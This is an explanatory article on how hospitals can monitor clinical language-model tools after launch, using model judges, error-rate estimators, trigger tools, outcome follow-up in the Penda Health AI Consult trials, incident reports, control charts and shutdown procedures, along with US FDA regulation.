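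The judge first decides whether the draft contains an error and, if so, describes it in its own words. It then chooses from a list of 59 kinds of error in five groups, including clinical reasoning, privacy and bias. Physicians wrote the first version of the list. A language model then read 1,000 conversations and proposed 13 more kinds, and a physician revised the result.

Another physician review, of 100 drafts, provided the reference standard:

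| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the physician's error labels that the judge found | 29% (30 of 102) | 58% (59 of 102) |
| Share of the judge's labels that were right | 23% (30 of 132) | 44% (59 of 134) |
| Drafts where all labels matched exactly | 33% | 50% |

Past replies helped, but more than half of the judge's labels were still wrong. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts, while the better judge flagged 36. Even if all 36 flags were right, 21 of the 64 drafts it passed contained an error. In the full set of 1,570 drafts, it flagged 307. If a third of the 1,263 it passed were also flawed, it missed about 420 flawed drafts. The true number may be lower, because the team deliberately included in the 100 many drafts that an automated checker had flagged, and some of the 64 may have been among them.

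Past replies are also an imperfect guide. If the clinicians in a department habitually forget to ask about pregnancy, a draft that leaves out the question will look normal.

### When the judge and the tool make the same mistake

A judge can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models from seven families on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked wrong answers as high-risk if they could lead to serious harm or delay. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk answer. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models chose a high-risk answer.

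If one of those models had given the answer and another had judged it, the second would probably have approved it. Wind and colleagues didn't test the models as judges, and a model may notice a mistake in someone else's answer that it would make itself. Multiple-choice questions also make models more likely to choose the same wrong answer. But agreement between 33 models is a strong reason not to treat a second model as an independent opinion.

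Adding a third model doesn't eliminate shared errors. Wind and colleagues had four groups of three models vote on answers. Without reference material, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions. The 34 models were wrong 26.5% of the time on average. If three models had that error rate and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and they would often choose different wrong answers.

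Confidence was not much help in detecting errors either. Wind and colleagues measured it by how consistently a model repeated its answer, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

Good evidence made a much larger difference. High-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% when the models received a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the right answer, but only to 9.6% when they received material retrieved from a radiology website. A judge that checks a date against the relevant note is therefore probably less prone to shared errors than one that assesses a diagnosis from its own medical knowledge.

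The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists bias towards models of the same family as a known problem, so using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution. Chung and colleagues used one Llama model to write the summaries, split them and judge them. But the errors in the radiology study occurred across all seven model families, so a hospital also needs to test its judge on errors the tool has actually made.

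### From flags to an error rate

Suppose that a judge flags 70% of wrong summaries and 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens when it reads 10,000 summaries.

| Summaries that are wrong | Wrong ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | Flag rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 35 | 995 | 10.3% | 3% |
| 500 (5%) | 350 | 950 | 13% | 27% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,400 | 800 | 22% | 64% |

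The flag rate barely doubles while the true error rate rises fortyfold. When errors are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms. The judge can still save reviewers a lot of work. In the middle row, 350 of the 1,300 flagged summaries are wrong, compared with about 65 if 1,300 were chosen at random.

A team can estimate the error rate from the flag rate with the same correction used for human reviewers. They subtract the false-alarm rate from both the flag rate and the sensitivity, then divide the first result by the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this method, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, for model judges. In the middle row, it gives the true error rate, (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 5%. But a hospital has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from cases that clinicians have labelled. If it estimates the false-alarm rate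 as 8% instead of 10%, the estimated error rate rises to 8.1%, and if it estimates 12%, the error rate falls to 1.7%. To know the false-alarm rate to within two percentage points, the hospital would need about 860 summaries that clinicians had checked and found correct.

The estimate becomes even less stable as the judge's sensitivity approaches its false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues' software flags 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete ones, so its overall flag rate can only vary between those two figures. If it flagged 5% of a hospital's notes, the estimated share with omissions would be 10.5%, but if it flagged 7%, the estimate would be 19.6%. The 24.6% and 2.7% rates come from constructed notes, and Fox and colleagues had to recalibrate their methods for notes from commercial scribes.

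A judge that misses most errors may flag nothing even when errors are present. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents outside medicine, describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. Without human labels, nobody could have put an upper limit on the true error rate.

### Combining the judge with a clinician's sample

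Another way to correct the judge starts from what clinicians find. They review a random sample, the judge reads both the sample and everything else, and the team adjusts the clinicians' error rate by the difference in flag rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version called PPI++:

error rate = clinicians' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate overall − judge's flag rate in the sample)

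The team chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. This λ is close to zero for a poor judge and larger for a good one. Suppose clinicians review 400 of the 10,000 summaries and find 20 wrong, or 5%. The judge flags 15% of the 400 but only 13% of all the summaries, so the sample probably contains slightly more than its share of errors. For the judge from the table, λ is about 0.25, so the corrected rate is 5% + 0.25 × (13% − 15%) = 4.5%.

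This judge makes the 400 reviews about as informative as 470 would be without it. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false alarm rate would make them about as informative as 1,000. A better judge may therefore cost less than more reviews, but a mediocre judge replaces very few of them. The method also misses the kinds of errors that the clinicians miss.

A practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that a hospital can in principle measure its judge's accuracy once and reuse the results when it changes the tool, as long as the judge still detects the same share of errors. That share may well change after an update, because a better model may make fewer obvious errors and leave mostly subtle ones. The judge's accuracy can also vary between cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which concerns online content, shows that the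 correction gives wrong estimates if the judge is less accurate on high-risk items and the team measured its accuracy on a convenient set of cases. In a hospital, the high-risk items might be summaries of very long records.

Kellogg and colleagues suggest that judges screen the outputs and people review the flagged cases, and stress that the judges also need validation and continuing oversight. Reviewing flagged cases shows how many flags are false, but not how many errors the judge missed. Clinicians therefore also need to review a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, without knowing its verdict, and repeat this review whenever the tool or the judge changes.

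## Working back from patient outcomes and incident reports

A user's complaint, a clinician's review and a model judge's flag all depend on someone or something recognising that an output is wrong. A hospital can also start from harm to a patient and work back to the output. Suppose Mrs Ellis's doctor relied on the March summary, thought she was still taking apixaban and renewed the prescription, and six days later she returned to hospital with a second bleed. Nobody has complained about the summary, but a program can find the admission in her record.

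### Trigger tools

A *trigger tool* is a program that searches health records for events that often follow a mistake, such as an unplanned return to hospital, and lists the charts containing them for clinicians to read. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, such searches can find events that would otherwise be missed or underreported. Someone still has to choose which events to search for, but a return to hospital can follow from many kinds of failure, including some that nobody has listed.

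Most of the charts that a trigger flags contain no mistake. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* applied three triggers to 2019 visits at five children's emergency departments: a return within ten days that led to admission, a move to more intensive care within 24 hours, and death within 24 hours. The triggers flagged 2,937 records. Reviewers set aside 95% of these after a quick screen, read the other 151 in detail, and found a missed opportunity for a better diagnosis in 76, or one in 39 of the flagged records. Returns had the highest yield, at 3.0%, and none of the 112 deaths involved a missed opportunity.

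*Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes filtering the charts before anyone reads them. A language model would extract the diagnoses, and a second step would drop cases in which the earlier symptoms had no plausible link to the later disease. A team monitoring a language tool can also keep only the patients for whom a clinician had opened one of the tool's outputs before the event. The reviewer then has to compare that output with the chart as it stood at the time, so the log must have kept both.

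A trigger can also fire before harm occurs. Mrs Ellis went home with a haemoglobin of 8.9 and was due a repeat blood count in a week. A program could flag every patient who leaves with a result that low and has no new test within 14 days. If several of the flagged patients' summaries had left out the repeat test, the hospital would have found a failure mode while there was still time to call the patients in.

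### Dizziness followed by stroke

Trigger tools find individual cases, while *symptom–disease pair analysis* measures whether patients sent home with one diagnosis return with a serious disease more often than expected. Dizziness and stroke are a well-studied pair. Dizziness usually has a harmless cause, often in the inner ear, but a small stroke can also cause it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs* describes dizziness as the stroke symptom that doctors are most likely to misdiagnose.

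A raw count of later strokes is not enough to identify missed diagnoses. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* looked back from stroke admissions in 2009 and counted the emergency visits in the 30 days before them. Dizziness accounted for 984 visits and superficial injuries for 1,003. Superficial injuries are such a common reason for emergency visits that some of these patients will have a stroke soon afterwards by coincidence.

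The Johns Hopkins method uses the same patients to estimate how many strokes were coincidental. It counts strokes in the 30 days after the visit and again from day 91 to day 360. The later window spans nine 30-day periods, so dividing its count by nine gives the number of coincidental strokes expected in 30 days. The reasoning is that the risk of a major stroke after a minor one levels off within about a month, so later strokes reflect the patients' ordinary risk.

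Suppose a group of hospitals has a language model that suggests diagnoses, and doctors use it for half of the dizzy patients they send home.

| | Doctor used the tool | Doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent home with "benign dizziness" | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strokes in days 1–30 (observed) | 25 | 22 |
| Strokes in days 91–360 | 72 | 63 |
| Expected strokes per 30 days | 72/9 = 8 | 63/9 = 7 |
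| Excess strokes | 17 | 15 |

If the true expected number of strokes were 8, chance would almost never produce 25, so doctors who used the tool very probably missed some. But doctors who worked without it missed only two fewer, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 12 fewer missed strokes with the tool to 16 more. Even if the tool raised the number of strokes above the expected level by half, the hospitals would need about 74,000 visits in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

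Few hospitals come close to those numbers. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet* gives results for 383,017 Medicare patients at 967 emergency departments from 2015 to 2017. The average excess was 17.7 strokes per 10,000 discharges. The average department had only about 400 such patients in those three years, so at that rate it would have had 0.7 excess strokes. The average excess had also fallen from 26.6 in 2009–2011, before these tools existed, though the set of departments changed. A hospital that compared its strokes before and after introducing its tool could therefore mistake an existing decline for an effect of the tool.

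The National Quality Forum's reviewers found the measure unreliable for departments with fewer than 250 such discharges in three years. They also doubted whether strokes after day 91 are always unrelated to the original misdiagnosis. If some are related, the expected count is too high and the method understates the harm. The measure dropped out of the forum's endorsement review in 2021 (*CSAC Memo*, 2021).

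The reviewers also commented that dizzy patients often receive a code for nausea instead, which keeps them out of the analysis. If a language tool that drafts notes or suggests codes started using "nausea" more often for these patients, some missed strokes would drop out of the count and the hospital would appear to have improved.

The results also arrive late. The expected count is not complete until 360 days after the last visit, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times. Johns Hopkins counts admissions to any hospital, which requires insurance claims or similar data. A hospital with only its own records will miss patients who go elsewhere, and patients who think the first hospital was wrong to send them home may be especially likely to go elsewhere.

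The method also cannot identify which of the 25 patients had a stroke that a doctor missed. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* notes that the method generally measures error on average and is hard to interpret for an individual. The hospitals could still read all 25 charts alongside the tool's answers. If the tool had called the dizziness harmless in several patients whose notes mentioned double vision, the hospitals would have a failure mode to investigate, regardless of the totals.

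### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has unusually detailed data on what happened to patients after a language-model tool checked their care. The tool, AI Consult, sends what the clinician has entered to the model, which looks for mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship.

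*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a decision support tool. The first, launched in February 2024, gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button to request it. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the model's responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team found nothing unsafe and gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The remaining case had too little documentation to assess.

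*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. At that rate, an audit of 99 responses would find no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 times, so the small size of Penda's audit does not explain why it found none. The tool or the way clinicians used it may have changed between the two reviews. Penda's own team may also have been more lenient, even though its definition of harmful advice included unnecessary tests.

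The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the clinician can choose to read, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, AI Consult ran in *shadow mode*, logging its responses without showing them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees are co-authors.

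A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen AI Consult's advice. After a first month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

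In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily have been due to chance. Clinicians were leaving red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda then coached the clinicians and told each one how they ranked, and the share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to about 20%.

The physicians on the panel saw only the notes, not the patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the documentation rather than the care. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

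### What Penda's follow-up calls could detect

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit and asks how they are. It calls some of the sicker ones after one day. It also records unplanned returns to its clinics.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better after eight days | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Went to a pharmacist | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Went to another clinic or hospital without a referral | 3.0% | 2.9% |
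| Made an unplanned return to Penda | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Feeling worse after one day | 3.3% | 2.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The last row comes from only about 500 patients, and about 61% of patients did not respond to the eight-day call.

With the number of responses it received, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect on recovery only if AI Consult had cut the share of patients who felt no better by about a fifth, from 4.3% to 3.4%. A large improvement in care could easily have had a smaller effect. Clinicians with the tool made treatment errors in about seven fewer visits per 100. If one in 20 of the avoided errors would have left the patient still unwell on day eight, the share of patients who felt no better would have fallen by less than 0.4 percentage points.

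Rare harm would have been even harder to see. If AI Consult had seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, about four of the 20,589 visits in its group would have led to serious harm. At the usual response rate, Penda would have reached one or two of those patients, and their answers would have been among about 300 from people in that group who felt no better. Penda would also have been less likely to reach patients by phone if they were in hospital or had died.

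One outcome looked better among patients whose medicines a physician rated as inappropriate. Of these patients, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A tool that encouraged needless antibiotics might therefore have improved this figure.

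Penda's staff also filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI Consult group. For each report, reviewers compared what happened with the tool's logged responses. In three of the five reports from the group without the tool, AI Consult had produced red warnings that the clinician could not see and that might have prevented the lapse. One of these reports concerned a young adult with chest pain who died. In three of the seven reports from the AI Consult group, clinicians had missed or not followed its warnings, and one of those patients, an infant with low oxygen, also died. In three others from that group, the tool had failed to suggest anything safer, including when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. The remaining three cases, two of them from the group without the tool, involved information that nobody had entered or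 a patient who left before completing care.

Korom and colleagues conclude that AI Consult did not actively cause harm in any reported case. But staff filed about three reports per 10,000 visits, while the physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated, so the reports cover a tiny share of the errors. Causing harm can also be hard to separate from failing to prevent it. If the clinician saw a green tick after entering the drug for the pregnant woman, the tick may have removed a doubt about prescribing it.

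### A trial with better follow-up

A later trial of AI Consult lost contact with far fewer patients, about 1%. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 and kept calling those who did not answer. Family physicians who did not know which group each patient was in then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure. This included missed diagnoses, unplanned emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms.

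Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference probably changed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics; one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the other. A hospital that compared only the raw rates might have suspected slight harm, while the better, adjusted estimate suggests a modest benefit or none.

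The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, but not a change in rare harms. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The trial team reports that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients and warns against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety.

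The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, which the outcomes alone had not shown. They reviewed only red warnings, so they could not tell how often AI Consult had wrongly returned green.

### What incident reports capture

An incident report can reach the hospital within hours, while a stroke analysis takes more than a year. But staff have to file the report, and historically they have filed few. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals had failed to capture 86% of harm events, according to TechTarget. In the inspector general's 2025 report, described earlier, the figure was 49%. The 2012 figure covers incident reports (AHRQ PSNet, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012), while the 2025 figure also includes other surveillance systems, so part of the improvement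 may come from the wider definition.

Hospitals may have missed more than 49% of the 266 events. Fierce Healthcare reports that the inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, which leaves about 35% that they clearly had. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and they reported five.

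In 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, extended its national reporting network to errors involving AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can now use it to report a suspected AI error, even if someone caught it before it reached the patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues a hazard notice to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a risk. A hospital that has seen a fault once could learn from ECRI that others have seen it too.

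The network depends on people suspecting that an AI tool has made an error, and many are unsure whether they have seen one. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Most respondents' jobs include knowing about such errors, though they may see fewer outputs than the clinicians who use the tools. ECRI also notes that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs.

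### How harm from the tool gets another name

Suppose a nurse reports Mrs Ellis's second bleed and selects "medication error" as the incident type, because the doctor renewed a drug that colleagues had stopped. The report is accurate, but it does not mention the summary, which the nurse probably never saw. The doctor may no longer remember why the prescription seemed right. The hospital might respond with a reminder about prescribing after a bleed, and the tool would go on reversing the order of events.

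To attribute the harm to the tool, an investigator has to establish that the summary was wrong, that the doctor relied on it, and that the doctor would otherwise have acted differently. The investigator can use the log to settle the first point and to check whether the doctor opened the summary. The last point is usually a matter of judgement, since a hurried doctor might have renewed the drug from an old medicines list without reading a summary.

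A hospital can at least make sure that investigators see any outputs that may have contributed to an incident. A program could attach to every incident report, whatever its category, all the outputs about that patient that clinicians had opened in the previous 30 days. An attached output is not evidence that the tool caused the incident. If clinicians use the tool for 60% of patients, about 60% of incidents will have an output attached even if the tool has never harmed anyone.

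A case–control study, which compares harmed patients with similar patients who came to no harm, gives better evidence. Suppose reviewers check the summaries of 200 patients who bled while taking a drug that slows clotting, and of 200 who took such a drug and did not bleed. They find errors about the drug's dates for 24 patients in the first group and 8 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. The reviewers should not know which patients bled. The two groups also need records of similar length, because sicker patients tend to have longer records. Otherwise, a tool that makes more mistakes on long records would appear to cause bleeds that were due to the illness.

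## Deciding when a signal calls for action

Ratings, reviews, model judges and incident reports give a hospital dozens of figures to watch, and each month some will get worse by chance. Investigating every change for the worse will waste a lot of clinicians' time, but waiting for certainty will let many more wrong notes reach the record. The hospital has to decide in advance how large a change must be before someone acts, and what that person should do.

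### Changed inputs and worse outputs

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin and colleagues argue that a team should test for two changes separately. One is a change in the data going into the tool, such as longer records or more telephone consultations. The other is a fall in performance larger than a margin τ, which the team sets according to what would matter for patients:

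accuracy at launch − accuracy now > τ

In both tests, the team assumes that no such change has occurred (the *null hypothesis*) and rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely if it were true. A *false alarm* is a signal of a change that did not happen, and a *missed alarm* is a failure to signal a real change.

Tests on inputs are easy to run and very sensitive. Suppose an AI scribe writes 5,000 notes a month and the share from telephone consultations rises from 20% to 22%. Chance would produce a change that large only about once in 70 times, so the rise is statistically significant, but it would hardly affect the number of wrong notes. Performance tests, by contrast, can easily miss a large change because they depend on the few hundred notes that clinicians have time to review.

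Dolin and colleagues propose testing performance once the inputs have changed. That makes sense for the predictive models they write about, which normally stay the same until someone retrains them. But a vendor can change a language model while the patients stay the same, so a hospital should test performance every month, whether or not the inputs have changed.

A hospital needs an absolute limit on serious errors as well as a comparison with the tool's performance at launch, because a tool can fail to meet a minimum standard without getting worse. If it made serious errors in 5% of notes at launch and still does, the comparison won't trigger an alarm, even if 5% was always too high.

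### A control chart for 200 notes a month

A *control chart* plots the same measure every month against a limit that the measure would rarely cross by chance. If clinicians review 200 random notes a month and normally find a serious error in 5% of them, close to the rate at UC Davis, they should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 such notes a month. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected count, or about 19, so 20 or more notes with serious errors would raise an alarm.

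With that limit, the team would have a false alarm about once every 31 years. But the count would cross the limit in only about half of months if the error rate doubled to 10%, and in about one month in nine if it rose to 7.5%. A lower limit would catch more real changes but raise more false alarms.

| Wrong notes that raise an alarm | False alarms at a steady 5% | Chance of an alarm each month at 7.5% | Chance of an alarm each month at 10% |
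|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | One in 31 years | 12% | 53% |
| 17 or more | One in 3.5 years | 33% | 79% |

The only way to reduce both kinds of mistake is to review more notes. With 400 notes a month and a limit of three standard deviations, the chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate in any one month rises from 53% to 86%. At ten minutes a note, the extra reviews would take 33 hours a month.

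The chart also depends on a good estimate of the normal rate. If a small pilot put it at 5% when it was really 7.5%, the chart would raise a false alarm about every nine months. A stricter reviewer could also cause false alarms.

### Adding up the months

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total, so it includes evidence from earlier months that a monthly chart leaves out. Dolin and colleagues cite its use for tracking changes in the inputs of medical AI, but it also works for error counts. Each month, the team subtracts 12 from the number of wrong notes, adds the result to the total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The 12 lies between the 10 wrong notes expected at the normal rate and the 15 expected at 7.5%.

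Suppose the counts over five months are 14, 13, 16, 15 and 16. None would raise an alarm under either limit in the table. But the running total rises from 2 to 3, 7, 10 and then 14. If the team acts when the total reaches 12, it will act in the fifth month.

With this rule, false alarms are about as rare as with a monthly limit of 20. But if the error rate rises to 7.5%, the CUSUM takes about four and a half months on average to raise an alarm, compared with almost nine for the monthly chart. During the extra wait for the monthly chart, the higher rate would add about 500 notes with serious errors at a hospital with 5,000 notes a month. If the rate doubles, both charts take about two months.

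### The cost of watching everything

A team that tracks 30 measures monthly and investigates any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time should expect one or two false alarms a month. After six months of false alarms, people may well stop investigating. Setting a limit for each measure as strict as 20 wrong notes in 200 would reduce the expected false alarms to about one a year, but the team would miss many real changes.

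Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. A team that accepts two in ten of its alarms being false can use looser limits than one that wants almost no false alarms. But the team will probably gain more by choosing a few important measures, such as serious errors in long records, and reviewing enough notes to measure them well.

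### From inspection to shutdown

Inspecting some notes costs little, so the team can do it after a weak signal, such as 17 wrong notes in a month. Stopping a tool that hundreds of clinicians use needs stronger evidence or a more serious error. Suppose that the CUSUM for a summary tool has just crossed its limit. The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are:

1. Inspect the errors. Clinicians read the wrong summaries alongside the log entries. If half of them reverse two events, as Mrs Ellis's summary did, the tool probably has a specific fault. If they have nothing in common, the cause may be chance or a general decline.
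2. Correct the prompt or the data feed. The log shows which one to correct, because it holds the record as the model received it.
3. Restrict the use. If the reversals occur only in records that the software splits into chunks, the hospital can switch off summaries of those records and keep the rest.
4. Return to an earlier version. This is the obvious response if the errors began with an update, but it works only if the vendor still offers the old model. The contract should guarantee access to it for some months.
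5. Stop the tool. This is right when the errors could cause serious harm and nobody can tell which outputs contain them.

A hospital need not try these in order. One summary that mixed up two patients' records would justify stopping the tool the same day. But stopping has risks too. At Penda, clinicians who could not see AI Consult's advice made more treatment errors than those who could.

After a correction, the error count is likely to fall even if the correction did nothing. If 20 wrong notes in one month were bad luck, the count will probably return to about ten the next month. The team should run the affected cases through the old and new versions and compare the results. It also has to deal with the errors already in patients' charts. It can use the log to find similar outputs, then correct the notes and contact patients whose treatment may have depended on them.

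### Who can stop a tool, and what happens next

A hospital should give a named clinician the authority to restrict or stop a tool without waiting for a committee, and appoint a deputy for nights and weekends. The clinician should not be the executive who sponsored the tool, who would find it harder to admit that it was failing. A committee can review the decision afterward and should decide when to restart the tool. The clinician also needs a working way to shut the tool off. A single router like Stanford's should make it possible to cut off one model in every tool at once.

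When the tool is off, staff go back to reading the chart and writing their own notes, which takes longer. Paul Boyer, the psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay that he worries management will schedule more patients because the scribe is expected to save time. A clinic that has added patients can't switch off its scribe without running late or cancelling appointments, so it will be tempted to leave a faulty one running. It should decide in advance which appointments it would drop, and practise working without the tool once or twice a year.

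Some events should lead to a fresh review even if every chart looks normal, because a chart may take months to react and may never detect a rare failure:

- The vendor updates or replaces the model, or someone changes the standing instructions.
- The record system changes, for example with a new allergy form.
- A new department or group of patients starts using the tool, or clinicians start using it for a new purpose.
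- A patient comes to serious harm after a clinician relied on one of the tool's outputs.
- Another hospital, the vendor or a safety organisation reports a serious fault in the same product.

For a model update, rerunning the test set is a good start, followed by extra reviews of live outputs in the first weeks.

### Seventy tools and twelve more a month

Few hospitals have enough staff to do all this for every tool. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI, about a third of them developed in-house.

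If Inova had clinicians review 200 outputs a month from each of 70 features, at ten minutes each, it would need more than 2,300 hours a month, or about 15 full-time clinicians. Twelve new features would add 400 hours a month. Many of these features are not language tools and would not need such reviews, but even a quarter of the work would take almost four full-time clinicians. With ten measures for each feature and alarm limits set at three standard deviations, Inova should also expect about two false alarms a month.

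Inova used to track its AI in Word documents and spreadsheets, but now works with a company, Signal 1, on software that combines the inventory, approvals and monitoring. They found that designing measures separately for each tool took too long, so they developed standard sets. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says these cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs. For generative tools, Signal 1 says the measures might include whether an output is complete and supported by its source. Standard sets save time, but they can also miss the same errors in every tool, and the remaining 5% may include measures for failures particular to one tool.

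Mount Sinai has a separate assurance lab that tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterward. It is trying Signal 1's software on four quite different technologies, including one that helps with messages, to see whether it can match the lab's existing process with less work. Robbie Freeman, the chief digital transformation officer, says the hospital can't yet automate the whole process. Concentrating clinicians' time on the riskiest tools seems sensible, as long as someone occasionally checks whether the tools labeled "low-risk" really are.

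### What US regulators require

Many text-based tools for clinicians fall outside US medical device rules, so their manufacturers do not have the duties those rules impose. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains the four criteria software must meet to fall outside the rules. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as notes, single test results or guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

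The guidance lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among its examples of software that can meet these criteria. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a clinician a single diagnosis, if the alternatives are highly improbable and the software meets the other criteria. Software that advises patients or their carers counts as a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules for all of it. Software intended for urgent decisions also counts as a device, because the clinician probably won't have time to check its reasoning. A tool designed to assess emergencies like Mrs Ellis's possible second bleed would be a device, but a general chat tool that her doctor used for the same purpose might not be, because the classification depends on the maker's intended use.

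The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for treating urgent decisions differently. But the experiments with wrong advice suggest that clinicians often follow such advice even when they have time to check it. A rule that depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation offers limited protection if many don't review it.

AI scribes may not have to meet the four criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has indicated that some clinical documentation software counts as administrative support, though how far this extends is unclear. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, told HealthDay that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribes.

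MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that uses generative AI. One lawyer it interviewed said that companies are concentrating on uses that the device rules don't cover. Even being a device does not guarantee monitoring, since Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

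In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on possible changes in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a change in policy. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists the paper's options for monitoring after launch: periodic benchmark tests, clinicians' review of samples, and checks for declining performance. Lenz thinks some of these may need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates to another company's model. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November and still had to develop a policy.

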